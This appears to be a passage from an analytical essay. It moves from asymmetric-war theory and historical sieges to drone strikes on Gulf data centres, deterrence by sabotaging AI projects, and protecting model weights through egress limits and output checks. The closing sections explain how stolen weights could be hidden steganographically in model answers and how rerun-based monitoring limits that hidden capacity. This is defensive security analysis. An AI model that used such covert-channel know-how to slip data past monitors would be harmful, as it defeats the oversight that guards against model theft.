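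The stronger side must also choose between spreading its troops out to control territory, which makes small groups vulnerable, and concentrating them, which leaves territory unguarded. Sending more troops eases this problem but increases opposition at home. Mack notes that at the peak in 1968 the United States had only about a quarter of 1% of its population in Vietnam. That year's Tet offensive was a military defeat for the Communist side, yet afterwards the US government refused the army's request for 200,000 more men.

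Mack assumed that the weaker side had survived and asked only how it then won, which leaves out survival, the hardest part for most weak defenders. A stronger attacker can also have as much at stake as the defender. Mack accepted that the Soviet Union had crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, where it moved quickly and thought its own security was at risk.

Events have since tested two forecasts in his article. He argued that a dictatorship could also split over a distant war, and gave Portugal's wars in Africa as an example. Portuguese officers overthrew their government before the article came out, and Portugal soon gave up its colonies. He also thought that Britain's only remaining question in Northern Ireland was when and how to withdraw, but Britain kept troops on operations there until 2007, and Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom.

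### Whether the match of strategies decides

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, objected that a state's power is a poor guide to how much it cares about winning. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics from 1899 to 1902 because it believed its route to India, and so its empire, depended on southern Africa. Unequal stakes also don't explain why some of these wars end in weeks and others last for years, or why weak sides have done better over time.

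Arreguín-Toft proposed that the combination of the two sides' strategies determines the outcome. A *direct* strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, and an *indirect* one targets its will to fight. The strong side can attack directly, or indirectly through what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, mostly systematic violence against civilians. The weak side can defend directly, or indirectly as guerrillas, who avoid pitched battles. If both sides choose the same type of strategy, the weak side has no protection from the other's strength and should lose quickly. If they choose different types, the war should drag on until the strong side tires of it. For example, an army built for pitched battles struggles to find guerrillas.

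To test this, he listed 197 wars between 1809 and 1998, mostly from the Correlates of War database. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, halved the result for the stronger side because strong states have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the stronger side's figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. He then classified the two sides' strategies in each war as the same or opposite. If the strategies changed during a war, he used the final combination, and if several ran at once, he judged which predominated. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as failures for the strong side.

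The weak side won nearly 30% of the wars overall, but 63% of those in which the two sides took opposite approaches. When the approaches were the same, the strong side won 76% of the wars. Outside support does not seem to explain this difference, because even weak sides without it were three times as likely to win when the approaches were opposite. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years compared with 2.7 for wars with the same approach.

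The 63% rests on only 22 wars listed in the appendix as having opposite approaches, of which the strong side failed to win 14. If those 22 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%. The classification also involves a lot of judgement. Arreguín-Toft describes Vietnam, his main case study, as a war of opposite approaches in a footnote, but the appendix lists it among the same-approach wars. Moving it would barely change the percentages.

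The weak side avoided defeat in roughly 50 of the wars whose strategies he could classify, but in about 35 of those the two sides used the same approach, and the theory expects the strong side to win such wars. One reason is probably that he measures strength by counting people. The appendix records the Second Opium War as a failure for the strong side, which makes sense only if China was the strong side and Britain and France were the weak one. Israel is likewise the weak side in the Six-Day War of 1967. These were victories for better armed or better organised forces, and attrition had little to do with them.

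The theory also explains only a small part of the trend. In the appendix, the weak side avoided defeat in about one in eight wars that began before 1850 and in about half of those that began from 1950 onwards. Opposite approaches rose from 6% of wars to 22% over the same period. At the success rates he reports, that increase would have raised the share of wars in which the weak side avoided defeat by about six percentage points, but the share rose by around forty.

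Souva (2007) raised a more basic problem in his review of the book that grew out of the article and reports almost the same percentages. Geography, technology, the type of government and the leader's character all influence a state's choice of strategy, and may also influence the result. For example, a movement with mountains to hide in is more likely to fight as guerrillas, but the mountains, rather than the strategy, may be what saves it. Souva also thought the tests of other explanations were incomplete, and pointed out that the combined figures do not show how often guerrilla warfare fails.

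The finding is also discouraging for anyone guarding a single asset. Guerrillas survive by giving ground, and Arreguín-Toft stresses that this leaves their farms, families and towns in enemy hands. A garrison guarding a port would lose it by retreating into the hills. Someone who must keep one particular place generally has to defend it directly, and when the strong side also attacked directly, it won about three times out of four.

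### The Lines of Torres Vedras, 1810–11

In 1810 Napoleon sent Marshal André Masséna with about 65,000 men to drive the British out of Portugal. The British commander, Lord Wellington, had been preparing for this since the previous autumn. Lisbon lies at the end of a peninsula between the Atlantic and the wide estuary of the Tagus. Portuguese labourers and British engineers had secretly built chains of forts, known as the Lines of Torres Vedras, across the peninsula.

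Wellington first fought on a ridge at Bussaco on 27 September, where the French lost between 2,500 and 4,500 men and he lost about 1,300. Masséna then found a way round the ridge, and Wellington withdrew behind the Lines, which the French could not go around. After two days of fighting near Sobral in mid-October, Masséna decided not to storm the Lines.

The outcome then depended on food. The Royal Navy could supply Lisbon by sea. Masséna's supplies had to cross Spain by land, where guerrillas attacked convoys and tied down French troops who might otherwise have joined him. Wellington had also ordered people in the French army's path to leave and to remove or destroy their food and mills. Masséna waited in front of the Lines for a month, fell back to an area with more food, and began his retreat in early March 1811. He had lost about 21,000 men to hunger and disease.

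That is around 2% of his army a week, much slower than the losses from yellow fever at its worst. The French held on longer than Wellington expected, partly because villagers had hidden food instead of destroying it, and soldiers tortured people to find it. A defender who relied on hunger would have needed stores for at least five months, far more than a typical besieged town could hold.

France had far more soldiers than Wellington in the Peninsula as a whole, but he had at least as many behind the Lines as Masséna had in front of them. The campaign is good evidence that supply shortages can defeat an army that has not lost a major battle there, but much weaker evidence that a small garrison could defeat an attacker this way.

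The people of central Portugal suffered most. Refugees crowded into Lisbon and the country behind the Lines, while others starved in the hills or were killed by French foragers. Estimates of the civilian dead run into the tens of thousands, probably more than the French lost. Wellington's cost-exchange ratio was very favorable if one counts only soldiers, but it may have been below one if Portuguese civilians are included. The calculation above doesn't specify whose losses count toward *c*, and a commander who leaves out civilians outside his defenses will find attrition much easier to justify than those civilians will.

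### The Winter War, 1939–40

The Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939, after the Finns refused to give up territory near Leningrad. The Soviets had about 46 times Finland's population and sent thousands of tanks against the Finns' 32. In the northern forests, the Finns trapped Soviet columns on single roads and destroyed them piece by piece. On the Karelian Isthmus, the main route between Leningrad and southern Finland, they held a fortified line until February.

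Finland lost about 26,000 dead or missing in the Winter War. Estimates of Soviet dead or missing range from 127,000 to 168,000, about five to six and a half for every Finn. Yet in the peace treaty of 12 March 1940, Finland gave up roughly a tenth of its territory, more than Moscow had asked for before the war. About 410,000 people, 12% of the population, had to find new homes.

An exchange of five or six to one was not nearly enough against an enemy with 46 times as many people. Finland lost about 0.7% of its population and the Soviet Union at most 0.1%, so Finland's proportional loss was at least seven times as large. The Soviet command also learned from its early failures. It paused in January, changed commanders, brought up more artillery and broke through the line in February. By March the Finnish army was short of shells and had almost no reserves left. Britain and France were planning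 to send troops, but Norway and Sweden would not let them cross, and Finland made peace before any of them arrived.

The war fits both theories fairly well. Leningrad lay only about 30 kilometres from the old border, so Moscow had the kind of security interest that Mack thought had kept it determined in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Arreguín-Toft lists the war as a win for the stronger side in which both sides used the same approach.

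But a list of wins and losses does not show that Finland kept its independence. Moscow had set up a puppet government for the country at the start of the war, but dropped it to make peace with the real one. Heavy Soviet losses probably helped persuade Stalin to settle, as did the risk of war with Britain and France, though it is hard to say which counted for more. The defence therefore failed if the asset was Karelia but succeeded, at great loss to Finland, if it was Finnish independence.

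### Why remembered last stands mislead

People tend to remember a small force that held out against a large one because it was surprising. Suppose 100 weak garrisons resist strong attackers and 30 succeed, which is close to the rate in the wars Arreguín-Toft studied. If later writers describe 15 of the successes but only five of the failures, a reader will find that weak garrisons won 15 times out of 20 and will think their odds are 75% instead of 30%.

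Failed defenses such as Thermopylae can also become famous, but usually because the defenders fought unusually well or died bravely. A typical garrison can therefore kill fewer attackers than these stories suggest. Chroniclers often also exaggerate the odds against the defenders.

A systematic list removes only part of the bias. Arreguín-Toft counts only wars that killed at least 1,000 people a year in battle. This leaves out weak states that gave in without much fighting, which makes weak states look more successful than they are. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union made demands on Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as well as Finland. The three Baltic states agreed to accept Soviet bases, and the Soviet Union annexed them the next year. Of the four countries, only Finland is on the list. The comparison also suggests that resistance may have saved Finland from something worse, although Finland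 had more difficult terrain and a larger population than any of the other three.

The historical record is also biased in the other direction, because the best defences may prevent a battle altogether. If an attacker sees a fortress and goes elsewhere, historians have little to write about and no simple way to tell whether the fortress was the reason.

A defender's estimate of his chances also depends heavily on which historical cases he uses. Defenders won most of the European sieges that McNeill cites, while the weak side succeeded in fewer than a third of Arreguín-Toft's wars. But the sieges, unlike the wars, were not selected for a great difference in strength. A defender can get a more realistic estimate by choosing cases that resemble his own in strength, supplies and hope of relief, and by choosing them before he checks who won.

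## Protecting data centres from physical attack

The besiegers at Cartagena and Havana had to capture and hold the cities, which gave the defenders time. An attacker who only wants to wreck a data centre can send drones from another country. Iran damaged three of Amazon's data centres this way in March 2026, so the older methods can now be tested against a real case.

### The strikes of 1 March 2026

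Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, rents computers and storage to governments, banks and other businesses. It groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three *availability zones* that can take over from one another. The zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). AWS had one region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and another in Bahrain.

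The United States and Israel began attacking Iran at the end of February. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones, which explode on impact, hit two AWS data centres in the UAE. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. The authorities also cut the electricity, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

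Two of the three UAE zones went offline together, according to the newsletter Memorandum. It lists the ride-hailing company Careem, the financial firms Alaan and Hubpay, and several large banks among those that reported outages. AWS urged its customers to move their work to other regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026).

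By 3 March AWS was reporting progress on recovery in the UAE, but this proved too optimistic. In April a second zone failed in Bahrain and took the whole AWS region there offline. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026) noted in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* that nobody could independently verify the claim. In September more than 130 services in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain were still down, and AWS had restored only five in each country.

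*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September AWS gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. AWS said it had "exhausted every option" in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). It is still working on the other two UAE zones and promises its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

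Iran's Fars News Agency said the attackers chose the Bahrain site to find out how such centres support enemy military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including an AI model for some intelligence tasks, but Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, found no public evidence of whether the strikes affected that work. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, RUSI, a British defence institute, judges it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the two UAE sites, but highly unlikely that it knew whether they handled any military work. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to harm Gulf states and American companies, learn something about military use, and disrupt everyday life.

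An article from Georgia Tech, however, gives reasons to doubt that Iran planned to hit data centres. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and only a small share of those that reached civilian targets, including airports and hotels, struck data centres. Data centres are large and easy to hit, so they may have been convenient targets in a wide bombardment. Iran's later statements make this explanation less convincing, though Iran could have been claiming a plan after the fact.

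### Later attacks and threats

On 11 March an outlet linked to the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE that Iran intended to strike. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the American research institute CSIS, reports that a strike on a bank's data centre in Tehran interrupted pay to Iranian forces the same day. At the end of March the Guards threatened 18 American companies, according to the Asia Society. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, a large AI data centre then under construction, as a possible target.

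Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region by August, according to a CNN report cited in UDN's *軍事攻擊…資料中心新風險* ("Military attack, a new risk for data centres").

Attacks on data centres also spread to the war in Ukraine. On 23 September a Russian attack destroyed a data centre in Kyiv belonging to the hosting company MiroHost. In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex, disrupting email, payments and navigation. Mint's *Decoded* reports that these sites housed three supercomputers built with American chips, which Russia finds hard to replace, and that Ukraine then struck a data centre that Russia's largest bank was building.

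### Did the strikes work?

The Gulf states had courted technology companies with cheap energy, plentiful money and easy building permits, but the war added a risk that investors had largely ignored. Doug Madory, who studies internet traffic for the security firm Infoblox, compared data centres in the Gulf to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off." OpenAI had agreed to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi but had not signed a lease by September. Zachary Kallenborn, who had discussed the risk to such infrastructure with senior officials in many countries, told Kahn that "basically no one" was thinking about it systematically.

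Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran failed. Gulf governments invest for decades and do not panic as ordinary shareholders do. Their energy is still cheap, and their location still lets them serve South Asia with a delay of 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the US east coast. An American investor confirmed a $20 billion partnership with Qatar during the war. Amazon and Microsoft said in August that they would still open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year.

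Soliman was writing in May, before AWS wrote off the data and the UAE's change of plans became public. In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the government was revising the 5-gigawatt project. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, it will probably become a network of sites across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI also reported good progress.

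This evidence suggests that Iran's few drones did not stop the building but probably forced an expensive redesign. Iran was the weaker side in its war with the United States, and it used attrition much as a weak defender would, by finding somewhere to make the stronger side's costs add up. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations gives this reading in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), where she says that attacks on civilian infrastructure show an enemy that there are many ways to raise the cost of fighting.

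### A pass with no sides

Soldiers in a narrow pass have to queue, but drones can approach a data centre from any side. Their routes all meet at the target, so the smallest defence that covers every route is a dome over the building. Soliman writes that the Gulf states could either buy air defences for each cluster of data centres or rely on national systems, which have far more ground to cover.

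A defence close to the building has little time to work. If radar picks up a drone 30 kilometres away and it flies at 180 kilometres an hour, the defenders have ten minutes. Fences and locked doors do not slow the drone down. AP points out that the guards, cameras and alarms at AWS's data centres are there to keep out intruders, not missiles.

Air defence also has to be almost perfect, because one drone may be enough. Suppose the defenders stop each drone with probability *p*, and that what happens to one does not affect the others. They stop all of *n* drones with probability *p*ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gets through is

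1 − *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.9 and 20 drones, this is 1 − 0.12, or 88%. Better defences help, but slowly at first:

| Chance of stopping each drone | Average number that get through, out of 20 | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 64% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.995 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 2% |

According to Soliman's figures, Iran launched 5,208 drones up to 6 May, and 253 of them hit something. About 95% of the drones and 93% of the ballistic missiles hit nothing. He concludes that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible". That record is good for a whole country, but at the same rate a site facing 20 drones at once would still take at least one hit about 63% of the time. Some drones may also have crashed or missed on their own, so the true interception rate may have been lower than 95%.

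Two independent layers of defence can protect a data centre much better than one. If each stops 90% of the drones that reach it, only 1% get past both, and the chance that at least one of 20 drones hits falls from 88% to 18%. But if both layers depend on the same radar, or if all 20 drones arrive together and the crews have only 15 interceptors ready, the real chance could be far higher.

### The price of stopping a drone

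Commonly quoted estimates put a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000 and a modern Patriot interceptor missile at about $4 million. The cost-exchange ratio for one missile against one drone is between 0.005 and 0.0125, so the defender spends $80 to $200 for every dollar the attacker spends. Both prices are rough, but even large errors would leave the ratio far below one. Firing one such missile at each of the 5,208 drones would have cost about $21 billion, compared with roughly $100 million to $260 million for the drones.

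A sensible defender would fire an expensive interceptor at a drone only if he had nothing cheaper. A gun or small interceptor that stopped a drone for $10,000 would raise the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's to between 2 and 5, which favours the defender. The outcome therefore depends heavily on having enough cheap interceptors and keeping the expensive ones for missiles that nothing else can stop.

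The ratio also leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects. The Wall Street Journal's report puts the cost of AI computing at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, including the chips, so firing a $4 million missile is worth it to save even a thousandth of that. But the defender can run out of missiles while many attacks are still worth intercepting, and RUSI lists depleting air-defence stocks among the purposes of Iran's strikes.

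The other historical forms of attrition barely apply to drone attacks. The British at Cartagena lost men to fever every day they waited, but drones can be stored without food or risk of disease. Iran launched from its own territory, so it did not weaken by advancing, as Clausewitz expected an invader to. It could still run out of drones, or decide that the damage it inflicted was not worth the reprisals.

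### Hardening and repair

A defender who cannot stop every drone can try to harden the site so that each hit is less likely to disable it. If 20 drones attack an unhardened site that any hit would disable, and each drone has a 90% chance of being intercepted, the site has an 88% chance of failing. If hardening means that only one hit in four disables the site, that chance falls to 40%. Without hardening, the defender would have to intercept 97.5% of drones for the same result.

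The UAE is considering blast-resistant concrete, electronic jamming, interceptors, and extra power and cooling, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. It may also put the most sensitive facilities underground or inside mountains. Screens around outdoor equipment and nets overhead cost less. An analyst at the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body, recommends both in Stokel-Walker's article *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* ("Our digital life depends more and more on data centres. How do we protect them?").

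People with money at stake are less hopeful. An executive at the insurer MSIG USA described data centres as big warehouses full of very expensive equipment, and said there are few good ways to strengthen them against bombs and drones. Oleksandr Olshansky, president of the hosting company MiroHost, told Stokel-Walker that no fire-suppression system can cope with a direct hit, and that real protection would mean building deep underground, which he considers unrealistic. It probably is unrealistic for an ordinary hosting company, but that is less clear for a government spending tens of billions. Hardening should still help against near misses, such as the one that damaged the Bahrain site.

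Private owners have even fewer options, because aviation law generally forbids them to jam or shoot down drones without permission. They can watch for drones but may have to wait for the state to act. Like a guard whose only job is to delay intruders until help comes, they depend on outside responders, but against drones they have only minutes and almost no means of delay.

Fast repair complements hardening, but the Gulf strikes suggest that it works badly while the war goes on. AWS was making progress two days after the first attack but was still mostly offline six months later. The damage was evidently severe, but Bahrain also lost a second zone in April, and new equipment in the same place would have been within range of the next strike. Specialised parts can also take a long time to obtain. Keeping spare parts can shorten repairs, but only a ceasefire or better air defence can prevent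 new strikes from undoing them.

### Copies in other places

MiroHost lost its Kyiv data centre completely, but only about one customer in 20 was affected because the company had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to take over. Olshansky said this required roughly doubling its capacity. For stored data and ordinary websites, reserve capacity abroad is the best defence available, since the attacker would have to hit several countries at once.

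AWS had also built spare capacity, but placed it too close together. Zones up to 100 kilometres apart protect against a fire or a power cut, which seldom reaches two of them, but a war can reach them all. Suppose a region has a 5% chance of war each year, and each of its three zones has a 50% chance of being destroyed if war comes. Each zone then has a 2.5% chance of destruction per year. An engineer who treated the three as independent would put the chance of losing all of them at 0.025³, or 1 in 64,000. The true chance is 0.05 × 0.5³, or 1 in 160, which is 400 times as high.

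Spreading data and computing work across distant regions solves this but creates other problems. The UAE normally requires domestic companies to keep their data in the country, and had to let some of them move it abroad after the strikes. RUSI mentions Estonia's "data embassy", a store of state data on foreign soil, as a way to reconcile such rules with the need for distance. Cost is a more common obstacle than these rules. Madory told Stokel-Walker that cloud companies already sell ways to spread work between distant regions, but that many customers don't use them because they are expensive and complicated.

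### Why training is harder to disperse

A bank can keep a copy of its records in another country, and that copy can be a few minutes out of date. But the computers that train a large AI model have to work together. In each step, every group of chips processes some of the data and calculates an adjustment to the model's weights. The groups then combine their adjustments before any of them starts the next step.

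Very fast cables carry this traffic within one building, but between cities it can exceed the connection's capacity. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each adjustment takes two bytes. A site has to send two terabytes after every step, which takes 16 seconds on a line that carries a terabit a second. If the computing takes ten seconds, the chips spend more than 60% of their time waiting. Engineers can reduce this by letting each site take many steps between exchanges. With 100 steps, waiting takes less than 2% of the time, but the sites' versions of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the training less effective. KultureGeek's *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA* predicts that the UAE will face this problem, because a scattered campus needs many more fast links and may be harder to use as a single supercomputer.

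Training progress is easy to back up. If a 100-day training run loses its data centre on day 60, an owner who sent a copy abroad every night has lost at most a day's progress, though every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. Finishing the run still takes 40 days on a cluster of the same size, or 80 days on one half as large. At $50 billion a gigawatt, few owners can afford to keep a spare, as MiroHost did. An owner with enough chips elsewhere could take them away from paying customers.

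Splitting a 5-gigawatt campus into five equal sites limits the damage from one successful attack to a fifth of the capacity. But the defender must then buy five sets of close air defences or leave each site with a fifth of the protection. Dispersal is therefore more useful against one devastating raid than against a long series of small ones.

### Deterring the attack

A company has to rely on governments to threaten retaliation. In the Gulf, such threats could do little more to deter Iran, because the United States and Israel were already attacking it. Deterrence might work better in peacetime, when the attacker still has something to lose.

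An owner can also try to give an attacker less reason to strike, perhaps by keeping military work out of civilian data centres. RUSI explains that a data centre serving both military and civilian clients may be a lawful target under certain conditions, and that an attacker usually cannot tell which sites serve both because cloud companies do not publish where each client's work runs. Separation would therefore help little unless attackers could see it, and it would not deter an enemy who wants to hurt the economy.

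*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as the most important need in AI security. The report is based on interviews with more than 20 people from industry, government and research, and a workshop to rank priorities. The strategy did not make the top six for cost-effectiveness, where a shared library of security tools and guidance came first. The group was small, and some of the report's authors work for companies that would profit from its other recommendations, though less obviously from a deterrence strategy.

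### Mutual sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different kind of deterrence. They want to prevent a race to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that got there first might dominate every other state or lose control of what it had built. Either way, its rivals would have good reason to stop it. They could start with spying and hidden sabotage, move to open cyberattacks, and strike the data centres as a last resort.

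Large AI projects are hard to hide and fairly easy to disrupt, so each side should expect a bid for AI dominance to fail, and neither should make one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want states to be clear about how they would escalate, and to build data centres away from cities so a strike would kill fewer people.

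If the threat of sabotage keeps governments from racing, a perfect defence would be dangerous. Suppose a government values success at 100 and would lose 25 if a rival sabotaged its project. If sabotage works with probability *s*, racing is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 25*s*, which is positive whenever *s* is below 0.8. At 0.9, the government stays out. If it then buries its data centres and reduces *s* to 0.6, racing is worth 25 and the threat no longer deters it. A rival that sees the construction might also decide to strike before it is finished. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in 1972 for similar reasons.

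In a 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr question the comparison between mutual sabotage and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under mutual sabotage a state has to strike first, against a project that may be legal, commercial and years from success. Attacking another nuclear power in this way would risk a war.

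Knowing when to strike may be harder still. Arnold calls this an observability problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival's secret project succeeded, and 20 from the conflict that a successful strike would start. It does better to strike as soon as it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the project is real. It could therefore attack when the rival probably has no such project. It could also make the opposite mistake and miss a real one. Hendrycks and Khoja defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing mainly that the alternatives look worse.

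The events of 2026 support part of the proposal by showing that a state can put large data centres out of action for months with fairly cheap weapons, and that another state's air defences may not prevent it. But Iran was already at war, so the events are weak evidence of whether a government would do this in peacetime to stop a project it feared. Most AWS customers also kept running from other regions. A large training run would be harder to move, but if its owner had saved the weights abroad, a strike would delay the run rather than stop it, and the attacker might have to keep striking.

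The proposal would in principle let a government defend a data centre against terrorists and small states while leaving it vulnerable to a great power. In practice this would be hard, because a defence that can reliably stop 20 Shaheds would also stop some of what a great power might send.

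## Keeping model weights from leaving

Stealing a model, unlike attacking a data centre with a drone, requires getting a very large file out. The exit is therefore the chokepoint, where the defender can limit how much data leaves each day. This egress limit can hold even after the attacker has broken into the computers that run the model, as long as he does not also control the device that enforces the limit.

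### How long a theft would take

Suppose the weights take up *S* gigabytes, the network lets out at most *B* gigabytes a day, and the thief can use a fraction *f* of that without anyone noticing. The number of days he needs to copy the model is

*T* = *S*/(*fB*)

If the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and the network sends 1,000 gigabytes a day, a thief who can use all of the traffic needs one day to copy the model out. If he can use only 0.5% of it, or 5 gigabytes a day, he needs 200 days.

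The extra time gives the defender more chances to notice the theft. If he has a 2% chance of discovering it on any given day, a one-day theft goes unnoticed 98% of the time, but a 200-day theft only about 2% of the time. This assumes that each day brings an independent chance of discovery. If a company's monitoring cannot detect the leak at all, the only benefit of a slower theft is that the company may have replaced the model with a better one by day 200.

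A public service cannot limit its outgoing data to less than its legitimate traffic. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that hundreds of gigabytes a day often flow in and out of the data centres that run such services. If ten million people each receive ten kilobytes of text (a few pages) a day, the company has to send 100 gigabytes a day. A thief who could use all of that capacity could take a one-terabyte model in ten days. If the company compresses its answers to a fifth of their size, it can lower the limit to 20 gigabytes a day, and the theft takes 50 days. But if it then switches to a model a tenth as large, the theft takes only five. The thief can compress the weights too, so the defender should calculate the theft time from the smallest version still worth stealing.

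Researchers were discussing such limits by 2024. One early advocate gave them about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to get past the building's physical security, and about a 60% chance of being a useful defence even without strong guarantees. The advocate later became less hopeful because companies had begun to favour smaller models that reason for longer before answering. However, most of that extra reasoning never has to leave the data centre, so it matters less than it might seem.

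In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had introduced "preliminary" egress limits among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its systems can block outbound traffic that looks unusually heavy. The company expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of the system. It also reported that working on the limits had forced it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to threats. This is the company's own account, but the benefit is plausible because limiting traffic requires first finding the routes it takes.

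### The draft SL5 standard

RAND's security levels run from SL1, aimed at amateurs, to SL5, aimed at top-priority state operations. In Rinberg and colleagues' summary, an SL2 system can probably stop professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whatever is easiest. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions. Each level describes the attackers a whole system should stop, so an egress limit alone does not put a company at any particular level.

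The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and can use a state's infrastructure and the access that state has built up over decades. A company could hardly expect to keep such an attacker out of every computer it owns.

The draft's outer barrier is an *air gap*, meaning that the network where the company develops and runs its most sensitive models has no connection to any outside network. Inside it are *weight enclaves*, smaller networks that contain the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility and runs only code the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave, even to the rest of the isolated network.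 Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to stop a theft even if the other measures fail and nobody notices the attempt.

According to the draft, the limit works only if the models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the company needs other controls. It can keep the outputs small by removing the model's reasoning from its answers, sending summaries instead of full results, or moving data-heavy work into the enclave. The draft leaves open how low the limit should be.

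An air-gapped network cannot serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more by using its best models for that research than by selling access to them. A company that also sold access to the same model would have to run another copy outside the air gap, and a sensible thief would target that copy instead.

The limit also makes it harder to spread training across several sites as a precaution against air strikes. In the earlier example of a model with a trillion weights, each site had to send two terabytes after every step, which would take 400 days at 5 gigabytes a day. The draft does not allow a network connection between enclaves, so anything over the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. The draft speculates that some kinds of training might work with one delivery of drives a day. It says that training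 across distant sites may otherwise prove impossible, and asks for ideas.

This is a first version and covers only part of what SL5 would need, mainly things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. The group behind it wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but they and their employers do not necessarily endorse all of it.

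### Checking the answers

A company that serves a model to the public has to let its answers out, and someone who controls the company's computers can hide stolen data in answers that look ordinary. Hiding data this way is called *steganography*. Simple filters that look for odd text catch only careless attempts.

Rinberg and colleagues propose to check whether the model would have given each answer. A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word, and usually picks each one partly at random. A starting number called a *seed* determines the random choices, so a second computer with the same model, question and seed should pick the same tokens. The company records every question, answer and seed, and an isolated server reruns a random sample of the questions with their seeds. If a new answer differs too much from the recorded one, the security team investigates.

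Uncompromised computers also sometimes get different results from the same calculation. They round numbers as they calculate, so the result can depend slightly on the order in which they add the numbers, and that order changes with their workload. In the experiments, this could change which token was chosen in only about 2% of cases. The checker therefore has to accept some differences, and a thief can try to hide stolen data in them.

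There is a limit to how much he can hide there, whatever method he uses. If the checker would accept any of *n* tokens at some point in an answer, that token can carry at most log₂ *n* bits of hidden information, so it can carry nothing where only one token is acceptable. With no checks and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is about 17 bits. Rinberg and colleagues estimated the remaining capacity by having four freely available models answer 500 questions from real conversations. For the largest, with 30 billion weights, the checks cut the usable share to less than 0.5%. This is where the 200 days come from. (The paper gives the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which would normally mean gigabits, but the sum only works in gigabytes.)

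The paper gives two different false-alarm rates. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%. A company would get up to 10,000 false alarms per million honest tokens checked at the first rate, and about 100 at the second. A busy service could not investigate the alarms one by one at either rate, so it would need some way to combine them, which Rinberg and colleagues leave to each company.

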